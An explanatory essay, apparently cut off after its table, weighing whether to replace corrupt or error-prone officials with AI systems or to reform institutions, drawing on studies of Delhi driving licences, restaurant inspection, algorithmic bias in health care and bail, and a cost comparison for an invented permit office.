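# Replacing People with AI or Reforming Institutions: How to Compare Two Remedies for Human Misconduct

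## What does it mean to replace people with AI instead of reforming the institution?

When police officers, judges, doctors, auditors and other people whom the public has to trust decide badly or dishonestly, there are two broad remedies. One is to hand some of their decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that makes the kinds of judgements that used to need a person. The other is to keep the people and change the institution's hiring, training, rules, pay, oversight and penalties for cheating. Both remedies have worked in some places and failed in others. A useful comparison therefore starts with what went wrong in a particular job and weighs a specific AI system against a specific reform for that job.

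### The driving examiner

Testing learner drivers is a small job that gives officials an obvious chance to take bribes. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006), in *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, followed 822 men through the process of getting a licence in New Delhi. On average, the men paid more than twice the official fees, but hardly any of the extra went directly to officials. About three quarters of the applicants hired an "agent", a fixer who, the researchers concluded, bribed officials on the customer's behalf. Only 12% of the agents' customers took the official road test.

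In this randomised trial, the researchers assigned people to three groups by chance. One group could earn a large cash bonus by getting a licence within 31 days, a day more than the legal minimum. Another got free driving lessons, and a comparison group got neither. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a large later difference almost certainly comes from the bonus or the lessons. The bonus group was about 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to get a licence. Yet 69% of the bonus group failed a surprise road test afterwards, and failing meant the tester refused to take the man out on the road at all. Knowing how to drive helped much less in getting a licence. The working paper reports no statistically reliable advantage for the lesson group, though the published version, *Obtaining a Driver's License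 in India*, reports that the lesson group was more likely than the comparison group to get one.

The researchers also sent actors to the agents with different stories. Agents quoted an actor who had no time to learn to drive the same price as anyone else. They were much more likely to turn away an actor without proof of age or address, and almost none could get around the 30-day waiting period. Bertrand and colleagues suggest this is because a supervisor can check a document or a date later, but nobody can check afterward how an applicant drove.

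A government that wanted driving licences issued honestly could pay examiners more, prosecute a few of them, send undercover applicants, or film every test. It could also replace the examiner with software, as the Indian city of Dehradun did in July 2019 with Microsoft's *HAMS*, which uses a smartphone mounted on the windscreen. The candidate drives alone. The software confirms that the driver is the person who registered, tracks the car's path through manoeuvres such as parallel parking, checks for a seat belt and for glances at the mirrors, and produces a result with supporting video. By February 2021 it had run more than 10,000 tests, and Microsoft puts its accuracy at 98%. The pass rate was 54%, compared with more than 90% under human examiners.

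That drop is striking, but its cause is hard to determine. The figures come from the developer and compare one office before and after the change. They don't show what would have happened in that office over the same months under a different remedy or none. A comparison group, like the one in Delhi, can provide an estimate, but Dehradun's figures have no such group. The test may also have become harder, since the software checks things that an examiner could easily let pass, and a stricter test fails more people even when the examiner is honest. A machine in the car also doesn't catch anyone who gets a licence without taking the test, which is how most of the agents' customers in Delhi got theirs. Perhaps the video matters more than the automated verdict, because it gives supervisors the record they lacked. In that case, a camera and a human examiner might have achieved much of the same effect.

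The Delhi trial varied what applicants wanted and how well they drove, so it diagnosed the corruption but did not test any remedy. Bertrand and colleagues decline to call the corruption inefficient in itself, because that judgement depends on which tools would reduce it and what distortions those tools would cause.

### Error and misconduct

From here on, an error is an unintentional wrong decision caused by ignorance, fatigue, bias or inconsistency, such as when a driving examiner misses a rolling stop at the end of a long shift. Misconduct is a knowing or reckless breach of duty, such as brutality, bribery, fraud or false reporting. It includes an examiner signing a pass for a man who never turned up. Both everyday talk and research about corruption can blur this distinction. One of the two definitions of corruption that Bertrand and colleagues use covers any misapplication of the rules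 by an official, whether or not the official gains from it.

Errors follow two patterns, bias and noise, which need different fixes. Bias pushes decisions in one direction. For example, an examiner might unknowingly mark young men down for a manoeuvre that would pass from anyone else. (Doing so on purpose is misconduct.) Noise is unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases. Decisions may be right on average even though each person's result depends on who is on duty.

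Noise has been measured in restaurant inspection. In a trial that began in 2014, Daniel E. Ho of Stanford Law School and colleagues worked with the food safety staff of King County, which includes Seattle. A randomly chosen half of the inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks paired with a random colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection and scored violations separately. They disagreed nearly 60% of the time, although they were looking at identical conditions. The county then used the disagreements to identify confusing parts of the health code and train inspectors on them, without handing any part of the job to software. According to Stanford Lawyer, the law school's magazine, the inspectors in the programme later cited more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anything, so the staff became more consistent.

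A tired official and a bribed one need different remedies. Rest, a checklist or a second opinion can help an official who is trying to get the answer right. A bribed official already knows the right answer, so more training will not change what he does. The threat of prosecution may deter him, but it does little for a muddled colleague and may only make that colleague timid.

The record of decisions often doesn't show which of the two is at work. Examiners in Delhi failed about 35% of the applicants who began by taking the road test, and good drivers failed as often as bad ones. Bertrand and colleagues read this as a deliberate way of driving applicants to the agents, though a manager might take the results for noise and order a training course. The researchers also suspected some form of collusion, because every official gains when a colleague fails people arbitrarily. Peer review of the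 King County kind would probably do little in such an office, since the peers share the proceeds.

AI fits this scheme unevenly. A program that applies one fixed rule to every candidate removes the variation between examiners, but a biased rule would then affect every candidate. Software can't be bribed, but the people who buy it, configure it or enter its data may be.

### Three jobs for AI, six kinds of reform

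"Replacing people with AI" can mean three different arrangements. In substitution, the AI system makes the decision a person used to make, as in Dehradun. With a decision aid, the software recommends a decision but a person makes it, as when an examiner signs or overrules a proposed score. In AI monitoring, the system watches or ranks the people who decide, so that others can correct them. A licensing office might use software to compare pass rates across examiners and flag one whose candidates never fail.

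Most systems that people describe as replacing officials actually advise or monitor them. Courts that use risk scores, for example, generally give the score to a judge, who still rules on bail. Outright substitution is rare, though Albania's government promised it when it named an AI "minister" to handle public tenders. Even in Dehradun, the software took over only one decision, and officials still run the rest of the office. The distinction matters because advice, monitoring and substitution fail in different ways. A decision aid is useless if officials ignore it or can overrule it in exchange for a bribe. Monitoring is useless until a supervisor acts on the warning, so in practice it is a tool of institutional reform, even when it is described as an alternative.

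Institutional reform means changing how an organisation treats the people who make its decisions, and it takes six main forms. Selection determines who gets the job, through entrance exams, background checks or a ban on hiring people another office has dismissed. Training tries to improve what decision-makers know and how they handle hard cases.

Procedural reform changes the steps of the work. An office could assign examiners to candidates at random each morning, so that no agent knows whom to bribe, or it could require a checklist. King County required checklists in 2005 for roughly half of the violations in its health code. Reformers can also oversell their remedies. According to research published by the Cato Institute, they urged checklists on many fields of law and policy before anyone had rigorously tested whether checklists helped there.

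Pay and incentives affect motive. A higher salary gives an official more to lose by being fired, and a bonus rewards whatever the office chooses to measure, which can improve conduct or make it worse. Independent oversight gives a body outside the chain of command the power to inspect, hear complaints or send in undercover applicants. Liability makes the official, or the employer, answer for the harm in court or at a disciplinary hearing.

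An office can use several of these reforms at once, and alongside an AI system. Combining them is good practice, but it makes the effect of each one hard to identify.

### Weinberg's question

The idea of engineering around human failings is much older than AI. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) recounts a story often told by Howard Scott, an American engineer who led a movement for government by technical experts between the world wars. In Scott's story, passengers kept falling from the crowded running boards of streetcars, and laws, policing and public education had not stopped this, so engineers built cars without platforms.

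Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, generalised this kind of story by asking whether technology could replace what he called social engineering, meaning the legal, moral, educational and organisational devices that change people's motives. In an April 1966 lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, he said that each feat of social engineering seeks "in short, to improve human nature". He thought this was slow and uncertain work. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked whether a "Quick Technological Fix" could remove a social problem, or at least shrink it, without changing people's attitudes.

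His examples varied widely in quality. Following the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, he argued that safer cars would cut traffic deaths sooner than campaigns for careful driving. The intrauterine device required one decision from a woman, while the contraceptive pill required one every day. Desalination would give southern California more water without requiring anyone to use less. He suggested that the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than preaching had. The example closest to the present question, which he mentioned only in passing, was that cheap computers might improve elementary teaching without first improving the teachers.

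Alvin Weinberg's proposal for Watts shows how a technical remedy can work as intended and still miss the people whose behaviour caused the trouble. Riots broke out in Watts, a Black neighbourhood of Los Angeles, in August 1965 after police treated a Black motorist harshly. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, found Weinberg's letters about the riots. Two days after they ended, Weinberg wrote to a White House science adviser that riots seemed to come in the hottest weather and that the government might air-condition slum dwellings. He later put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 homes. Weinberg did say that cooler homes would only buy time for deeper changes, but his fix addressed the residents' discomfort and not the conduct of the police.

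Weinberg conceded that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and unstable, and to replace one social problem with another. He concluded that technology "will never replace social engineering", though it could give the social engineer more options and buy time. Two sociologists, Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer, later accused him of ignoring the social structure behind problems such as poverty. He conceded less in his reply, arguing that social fixes also have side effects and have gone wrong more often than technological ones. Johnston shows that he supported the same view elsewhere by citing Marxism and the strains on the US Constitution, but two examples don't establish which kind of fix fails more often.

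His argument also applies only partly to misconduct inside institutions. Weinberg thought social problems were hard because a solution has to persuade many people, whereas a single president could launch the atomic bomb project. An agency has dozens or thousands of examiners or inspectors, and their employer hires them, pays them and can dismiss them. Changing their behaviour may still be difficult, but it is a smaller task than changing how a whole country drives or uses water.

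In *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change* (1973), the sociologists Amitai Etzioni and Richard Remp examined evaluations of four devices and policies: methadone for heroin addiction, the drug Antabuse for alcoholism, the breath analyser for road safety, and gun control for crime. The breath analyser is the closest of these to an AI system in a public office, because it replaces a police officer's impression of a driver with a reading. Etzioni and Remp looked for measures that needed neither large new resources nor a revolution, and they broadly favoured such shortcuts. Dorothy Nelkin was less hopeful, arguing in a book of the same year, which Points' *Intolerable Normalcies* discusses, that methadone had a shaky future as a chemical "fix" for addiction.

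The usual complaint against shortcuts is that they treat symptoms rather than causes. Etzioni answered it in a 1968 article, which Newberry summarises in *Technological Fix*. Critics of brighter street lighting said that it only sent criminals elsewhere. Etzioni replied that no one knew where the criminals went, and that crime in the lit streets had at least fallen. He added that society often has to choose between treating symptoms and doing nothing, because a full cure is out of reach or politically impossible. His argument is strong where no workable reform exists, but that has to be established for each office. King County did have a workable reform, and half the inspectors spent one day a week on it for 16 weeks.

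## Why do some favour replacing people and others favour reform?

Weinberg and Etzioni defended technical shortcuts mainly because changing people is slow. Supporters of AI in public decisions often add that faults are easier to find and fix in a program than in an official. People who put reform first reply that the program is only one part of the court, hospital or agency that uses it, and that the harm often comes from another part. Hardly anyone on either side wants one remedy everywhere, and some writers who distrust AI would still use it for certain jobs.

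### Two studies of discrimination

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who also worked on the Delhi licence trial, made the case for repair in a New York Times column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). He contrasted two of his studies. For the older one, from 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand sent invented résumés to real employers and randomly chose which ones carried a distinctively Black name. A white-sounding name raised callbacks by 50%. In *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (2019), a lecture he gave that March, he added that the gap was wider for applicants with more skills, whose résumés drew a callback about 10.7% of the time with a white name and 6.7% with a Black one.

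The other study, published in *Science* in 2019, examined software that American health systems use to select patients for extra help, such as a phone line to someone who knows their case. The software gives each patient a risk score, and those above a set threshold are enrolled automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had about 28% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Software of this kind covered roughly 100 million people.

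The fault came from the developers' decision to have the software predict each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for sickness. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the scores understated how ill Black patients were. By the estimate in Mullainathan's lecture, choosing patients by illness would have raised the Black share of those enrolled automatically from 17% to about 36%.

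Mullainathan concluded from the contrast that bias is easier to detect and correct in software than in people. The résumé study took months of faxing and fake voicemail boxes, and it showed that employers discriminated on average but not which ones did. Testing the software required statistical analysis of existing records. The researchers and the manufacturer soon had prototypes of a corrected program, whereas training people out of implicit bias appears, in his words, "to have a modest impact at best".

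He compares updating one program with changing the minds of hiring managers across a whole economy, which is not quite a like-for-like comparison. Bias training is only one of the reforms available. An employer can also change its hiring procedure without changing anyone's mind, for instance by removing names from applications or asking every candidate the same questions. These changes are the right comparison for a software update, though they may fail and need testing as much as the software does.

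### The defects of human judgement

People are criticised not only for bias but also for noise, which means giving different answers to the same facts. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who wrote the book *Noise* with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, argues that algorithms can remove both. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) write that people prefer human judgement even though algorithms "generally outperform people" at forecasting or reaching a specified goal. However, some AI is noisy too. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may give different answers to the same facts.

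There are other ways to improve consistency, however. King County made its inspectors more consistent by pairing them up, and *Noise* recommends "decision hygiene", such as having people judge a case separately before they confer. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to comparing human and machine decisions in the first place. They liken it to "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones", because software changes what the decision is about, and facts that are easy to count displace those that aren't. Language models have weakened this objection somewhat, since they can read a letter or a case file that a scoring formula would have to leave out, but somebody still has to decide how much a defendant's remorse or a sick child at home should count.

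Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that the usual criticisms of AI also apply to people. In an essay based on that article, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), they say that human decision-making is already opaque, biased and unaccountable, as critics say machine learning is, and they list fatigue, failures of memory, racial and gender bias, and groupthink. They think an agency should automate a task only if it can state the goal precisely, has relevant, up-to-date data, and then confirms that the software improves on the present process.

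That is a sensible test, but it leaves out reform. One of their examples is the US tax agency, which faced a backlog of as many as 35 million returns in early 2022 and was trying to hire up to 10,000 people to clear it. Software could outperform the backlogged office and still do worse than the same office with the extra staff.

### Software that leaves evidence

A manager accused of discrimination may lie about his reasons or may not know them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) argues that software can make discrimination easier to prove. The paper distinguishes two programs that people often treat as one. The "screener" scores each applicant, and the "trainer" uses past data to build a screener that predicts a chosen outcome as well as possible.

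The screener and the trainer can both leave evidence for an investigator to check. She can change one feature of an application, run the screener again and see whether the score changes. She can't repeat a manager's decision in the same way with a different name on the résumé. She can also check which data the trainer used and what its builders told it to predict. These checks don't require understanding the code line by line, which Kleinberg and colleagues accept is often hopeless.

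Using AI to detect wrongdoing requires that somebody has kept the data and programs and must hand them over. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that the United States lacked the necessary regulation, and he called for a well-funded agency with trained auditors. So the argument for AI as a detector of wrongdoing depends on an institutional reform. Mullainathan also said in his lecture that if he wanted to discriminate and had to store everything, he would avoid using an algorithm. Record-keeping rules are therefore likely to catch careless employers more often than determined ones, unless the rules also cover human decisions.

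Kleinberg and colleagues add that software has no ulterior motives, and consumers seem to agree. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) report five studies in which people rated AI above humans at upholding rules that others had already set, because they thought it had nothing to gain. These ratings measure trust and don't show that AI enforces rules more honestly, and the company that sells the software does have something to gain.

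### The case for reforming first

Judges decide who goes to jail, even when they have a risk score to consult. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness is a property of a whole court system or job market, and that researchers go wrong when they treat it as a property of the software. For example, a developer might guarantee that a score, used with certain cut-offs, keeps racial disparities below a given level, but the guarantee may be worthless if judges follow the score for some defendants and ignore it for others. The paper calls this the Framing Trap, a failure to include the whole system in the model. It also describes the Portability Trap, which is moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold.

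Kleinberg and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that a properly kept record shows exactly when a person overrode the software. A court could then check whether its judges departed from the score more often for one race. The traps that Selbst and colleagues describe also apply to reforms. A training course that worked in one police force may fail in the next, and staff may claim to follow a new rule without doing so. Their work is therefore a good reason to test either remedy in the place where people will use it.

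Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, think the debate over whether risk scores are accurate or biased overlooks the more basic question of what the scores are for. A forecast that a man will miss his hearing doesn't show whether he plans to flee or can't get the day off work. Scores based on fixed facts, such as age and criminal record, mostly help a court decide whom not to release. Being jailed can then make the man lose his job and weaken his family ties, which makes later crime more likely and the forecast look right. Barabas and colleagues would use machine learning to find possible causes of crime, then test them and act on the ones that prove real. They therefore favour both a different use of AI and a change in what courts do with its results.

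The difficulty is that establishing causes can take years, and a judge has to rule today. In his lecture, Mullainathan treats bail as a prediction problem because, under American law, judges at that stage are supposed to assess the risk of flight and, in some states, the danger to the public. He calls parole a terrible use for prediction software, because the chance of reoffending is only a small part of what a parole board should weigh. On parole, at least, his view is fairly close to that of Barabas and colleagues.

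In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, starts from the proof that no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. In a made-up example, two groups of 100 defendants each await trial. If released, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would miss their hearings. A score flags 60% of these future absentees in each group, and in each group 60% of the people it flags really would be absent. By these two measures, the score treats the groups alike. But it flags 50 people in group A, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 people in group B, 8 of them wrongly. It has therefore wrongly flagged 40% of the reliable defendants in group A (20 of 50) and 10% in group B (8 of 80). As long as the groups' true rates of absence differ and the score makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all three percentages equal across the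 groups.

Green's solution is to look beyond the decision itself. An agency can ask why the groups' rates differ, and it can change what happens to the people it flags. Someone wrongly flagged is harmed far less if the result is a reminder and bus fare than if it is jail. Mullainathan accepts part of this, writing that better algorithms won't resolve deep structural bias. The usual objection, which Etzioni made long ago, is that society can't always wait until the causes are fixed. That objection is weaker against changing the consequences of a score, which may take no longer than installing the software.

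Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, go much further than the others and argue that AI damages institutions even when it works as designed. Staff who hand over their judgement lose their skill and stop passing it on. Rules are built into software, where nobody can question or revise them. People also deal less with one another, and so lose the habit of arguing in good faith. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who gets a bill for $100,000 from an agency that can't explain how its AI system found the debt. They also recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a false alarm. In their view, software that replaces such an officer will never refuse an order on principle.

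This argument is mostly reasoning from the features of AI, supported by examples and some early research on loss of skill. They concede that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", and that removing AI would not necessarily fix them. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied by asking "relative to what?" In a summary reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he says they compare AI with ideal institutions. His objection has some force in a place like the Delhi licensing office, where close ties between colleagues may have been part of the problem.

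Paul Horwitz reviewed both articles for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship, and thinks that question is somewhat beside the point. He suggests that Perlman is weighing harms against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey fear a loss so large and permanent that it justifies caution before the harm is proven. But he notes that commitment to institutions was fading well before AI arrived, which makes it harder to blame AI for the decline.

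### Is software easier to repair?

The health-care program is the best evidence for Mullainathan's claim, so each condition that made it possible to repair the program is worth checking.

The researchers' work depended on having both the program's scores and the patients' health records, and Mullainathan said in his lecture that such access is very rare. Outsiders usually have to study a system without it. Barabas and colleagues point out that American defendants receive their risk scores but typically have no right to see the calculations or the data behind them.

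Someone also had to notice the fault. The program was well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. A manufacturer who checked only whether the software worked as its developers had specified would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the disparity when they compared the scores with a separate measure of illness, and by then the program was in use across the country.

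It was easy to agree on what counted as wrong because the programme was meant for the sickest patients and the software was passing many of them over. Such agreement is rarely so easy in the courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, made unequal errors for Black and white defendants. The company behind it answered that the score was equally accurate for both. As the example of the two groups shows, changing a score to meet one of these definitions of fairness can make it fail the other. People may also agree on a fault but disagree about how to fix it. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a college whose applicants' recommendation letters reflect teachers' racial bias. Software could correct for this only if it knew each applicant's race, which discrimination law often tries to keep out of such decisions.

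In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose counting a decision as discriminatory if it favours one group over similarly qualified people from another, whatever the intent and whether a person or a program made it. Using the same standard for both would help compare the two remedies, though people would still have to agree on who is qualified.

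The owner also had to be willing. The researchers half expected the manufacturer to deny everything. Instead it reran the analysis on 3.7 million patients, confirmed the problem and worked with them on a correction that cut the gap in chronic illness by about 84%. Mullainathan takes this as a sign that the fault was an honest misunderstanding. But this is only one company, and an owner who profits from a fault has less reason to help. Amazon, by contrast, scrapped its experimental hiring tool when it turned out to be biased against women. As Mullainathan understands the press reports, the tool had learned to imitate the company's own recruiters. The recruiters stayed, so scrapping the tool removed the evidence of bias without changing how they hired.

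The health-care case met all four conditions, two of them largely by luck. But the 84% describes an improvement in how patients were ranked, and Mullainathan gives no figures for how many more Black patients then got help or whether their health improved. The error in his case was also unintentional, whereas in cases of misconduct the person who controls the software may want the fault to stay.

The claim also dates from 2019, when a typical system predicted one stated outcome and repairing it largely meant choosing a better outcome to predict. A general-purpose language model that assesses benefit applications has no such single target. An auditor can still change the applicant's name and run the case again, but if the result changes, finding and removing the cause may be much harder.

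### What evidence would settle

Mullainathan's case shows that people can find and fix faults in the software that public bodies use. A count of known faults, with the time each took to discover and correct, would show whether they usually do. A fair comparison would need the same count for human offices, covering complaints upheld and practices changed.

The two sides also disagree about how much people's conduct can be changed. Mullainathan's pessimism rests largely on evidence about bias training, which is among the weaker reforms. His contrast between people and algorithms would hold if outside inspection, random assignment of cases and a real threat of dismissal also failed, but it would lose much of its force if any of them changed conduct substantially.

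They also disagree about what staff do once the software arrives. Kleinberg and colleagues expect a record of overrides to expose bad human judgement, while Selbst and colleagues expect uneven overrides to undo the software's gains. An agency could check by logging each override and following what happened to the person concerned. Hartzog and Silbey's prediction would take longest to test. Researchers would have to compare offices that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, over enough years for experienced staff to leave. They could then see whether the replacements could still do the work and would still object when the software was wrong.

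## What should an AI proposal be compared with?

An AI system that decides 3% of cases wrongly is an improvement if officials now get 10% wrong, but it is worse than requiring a second signature on each file if that would cut their errors to 2%. The judgment depends on the baseline, the alternative with which the system is compared. Arguments about AI in public offices use five baselines. Four are options an agency can choose: present practice, the best reform as the office would really carry it out, a simple rule that needs no machine learning, and the reform and the AI together. The fifth is an ideal human or ideal machine, which no agency can choose.

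### Present practice

Coglianese and Lai would compare software with the process it replaces, but if that process is bad enough, any remedy will look good. Delhi's road test was no better than a lottery at identifying who could drive, so software could beat it and still judge drivers poorly.

Present practice also varies from one official to the next. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Given similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. A program that beats the average magistrate might still do worse than the best one. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) cautions that doctors also differ widely, and that chance can make a doctor with few cases look better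 or worse than he is.

Averages also don't show which cases a remedy would change. If officials and software agree on 9,500 of 10,000 cases, switching to the software changes only the other 500, so the comparison should rest on those. Economists call them the marginal cases. In the Houston study, Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of rulings that no simple formula could explain. Every one involved an error in the records, charges from outside the county that the data left out, or a detail the magistrate mentioned at the hearing. A program working from the same records would have lacked those facts.

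*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, examined marginal cases directly. Social workers decided which children to investigate, some of them with the help of an algorithm's risk score. The researchers then estimated what would happen if the agency relied slightly more on the score by requiring workers to investigate the highest-scoring children they had passed over. They found no significant expected benefit from these extra investigations, because workers who were free to use the score as they liked had already used it to achieve much of the possible reduction in harm.

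### Reform, rules and combinations

An AI proposal has to be compared with the version of a reform that the office would end up with. Randomly assigning files does nothing if the manager takes bribes to reassign them, and a pilot staffed by volunteers usually looks better than the same scheme a year later. Comparing the proposal with a weak reform, such as bias training alone, is equally misleading.

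For a fair test, an AI proposal should be compared with what a reform could achieve for the same money. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) gives a way to do this for agencies that look for the people most in need of help. Such an agency can improve its predictions or hire staff to screen more people. The method divides the gain from slightly more screening by the gain from slightly better prediction. If the result is 2, the extra screening is the better purchase as long as it costs less than twice as much as the better prediction.

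In Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' mathematical model, screening more people usually does more good than improving predictions when the software explains about a fifth of the variation in people's outcomes, which they say is typical of current systems. Better prediction does more good when the software explains almost nothing or almost everything. They found similar results in the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. But they assume that screening someone who doesn't need help is harmless, which is reasonable for job counselling but much less so for a fraud investigation.

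Part of what an AI system achieves may come from treating like cases alike, which a fixed formula also does. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) built a bail rule from a defendant's age and number of missed court dates. The rule releases anyone who scores below 10.5, so it would release a 40-year-old who has missed two dates and gets 2 points for age and 8 for the missed dates. They estimated that the rule would halve the number of defendants asked for bail money, while the share who failed to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A machine-learning model that used 64 facts about each case did no better. Researchers have made the same kind of comparison for police misconduct in Chicago.

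Even if a developer shows that software beats judges, the court may not need the software. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a framework for outside reviewers, therefore includes a check on whether the system beats simple alternatives that don't use AI.

Simple rules have their own weaknesses. Applicants learn where the line is and adjust their forms to fall just inside it. A points table can't interpret an engineer's drawings or a long letter, but current AI models can at least try to. Many agencies already ration help by fixed categories, so the simple rule may be the present practice. Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, conclude that the drawbacks of such categories in American social policy have been studied too little, and that predictive algorithms could narrow some inequalities.

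A combination of AI with people or with a reform needs its own test. Solove and Matsumi doubt the "Better Together Argument", the claim that people and machines together decide better than people alone, partly because people are often bad at reviewing a program's output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges alone, a pretrial risk score alone, and judges who see the score. Decisions based on the score alone tended to be worse than judges' decisions, whether or not the judges saw the score.

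When AI is combined with a reform, people can also credit the software with improvements that the reform caused. If an office installs AI and starts spot checks in the same month, the AI's contribution is the difference between the results with both and the results with spot checks alone.

### Demsetz and the ideal decision-maker

Critics may compare a real court with a flawless program, or a real program with a wise judge who has plenty of time. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach", in which someone finds that a real arrangement falls short of an ideal and concludes that it is inefficient. He preferred to compare arrangements that could exist.

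He was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms spend too little on invention because it is risky, so government or another non-profit body should pay for it. Demsetz replied that studying private firms doesn't reveal how well government would do the job. The free-market Fraser Institute, in *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), compares the mistake to that of a skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other.

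Demsetz divided the mistake into three fallacies, and both sides of the AI debate commit them. "The grass is always greener" is the belief that a replacement must be better because the present arrangement is bad. Solove and Matsumi find it in what they call the "Awful Human Argument", the inference that machines must be better because people are flawed. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds it among AI's critics, who list a program's faults and demand human oversight without checking whether humans would do better.

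The "free lunch" fallacy is forgetting the resources an improvement needs. A plan for AI may leave out the staff who will hear appeals, and a plan for an inspectorate may leave out the hours officials will spend answering inspectors' questions. The remaining fallacy is assuming that "people could be different". Supporters of AI often assume that officials will follow its good advice and ignore the bad, while reformers often assume that supervisors won't take bribes.

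The mistake is hard to avoid even for people who write about it. Zhang expects that AI companies under enough market pressure will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". That prediction needs as much evidence as any claim about regulators. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, says that Demsetz's own 1967 article on property rights "exemplifies perfectly" the nirvana approach.

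The objection also doesn't prove that present practice is the best available. Demsetz accepted comparison with an ideal, provided that every practical option is compared with it, in a passage reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist in *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). A British case from the 1980s shows why this comparison is useful. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020) how a medical school used a program that had learned from its staff's past choices and, like the staff, discriminated against women and applicants from immigrant backgrounds. The program introduced no new bias compared with the staff, but comparing both with an ideal shows that both were unacceptable and that the school needed another way to choose applicants.

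### A formula for harm

An agency can compare its real options by estimating the expected harm of each over the same period:

expected harm = (number of decisions × rate of wrong decisions × harm of each) + harms the remedy creates + cost of the remedy

"Expected" means an average over the possible results, weighted by how likely each is. The number of decisions counts every case in the period, including those nobody appeals.

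The rate of wrong decisions is the share of decisions that are wrong in daily use, whether through error or misconduct. Test results leave out much of what raises it. Suppose software gets 3% of cases wrong in tests, but officials override a tenth of its decisions and half of those overrides are corrupt. The rate in the office is then 7.7%, with 5% from the overrides and 2.7% from the rest. It will rise further if nobody updates the software when the law changes. The rate is hard to estimate for any remedy, because an office seldom learns what would have happened if it had decided the other way.

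The harm of each wrong decision is the average loss to everyone it affects, in the same units as the cost. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals do different amounts of harm, the agency should calculate them separately and add the results. Some harms are hard to put in those units. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, points out that most comparisons of bail policies don't address how bad detention is. He describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson in which people chose between suffering certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it.

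The harms a remedy creates are losses other than wrong decisions, such as delay, lost privacy or the disappearance of skilled staff. Its cost includes a yearly share of the price of building it, plus wages, upkeep and appeals. Narayanan has seen few attempts to count the cost of human involvement in automated decisions. Yet a slightly more accurate program might not be worth buying if its results are much harder to explain.

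### An invented permit office

In this invented example, a city decides 10,000 building permit applications a year. Some officials take bribes to pass unsafe plans or to stop delaying safe ones, and 10% of decisions are wrong. Each wrong decision does $1,000 of harm on average.

The city could do nothing. It could rotate its officials, so that builders don't know whom to bribe, and pay an outside engineer to check random files. It could adopt a simple rule of approving any building within fixed limits on height and distance from the street. Or it could let AI software approve or refuse plans based on data that clerks enter, with or without the engineer's random checks. The table gives yearly amounts in thousands of dollars.

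| Remedy | Wrong decisions | Harm from them | Harms created | Cost | Total | Total if clerks take bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rotation with spot checks | 5% | 500 | 50 | 150 | 700 | 700 |
| Simple rule | 6% | 600 | 50 | 20 | 670 | 1,070 |
| AI approval | 3% | 300 | 50 | 250 | 600 | 1,000 |
| AI with spot checks | 2% | 200 | 60 | 380 | 640 | 740 |

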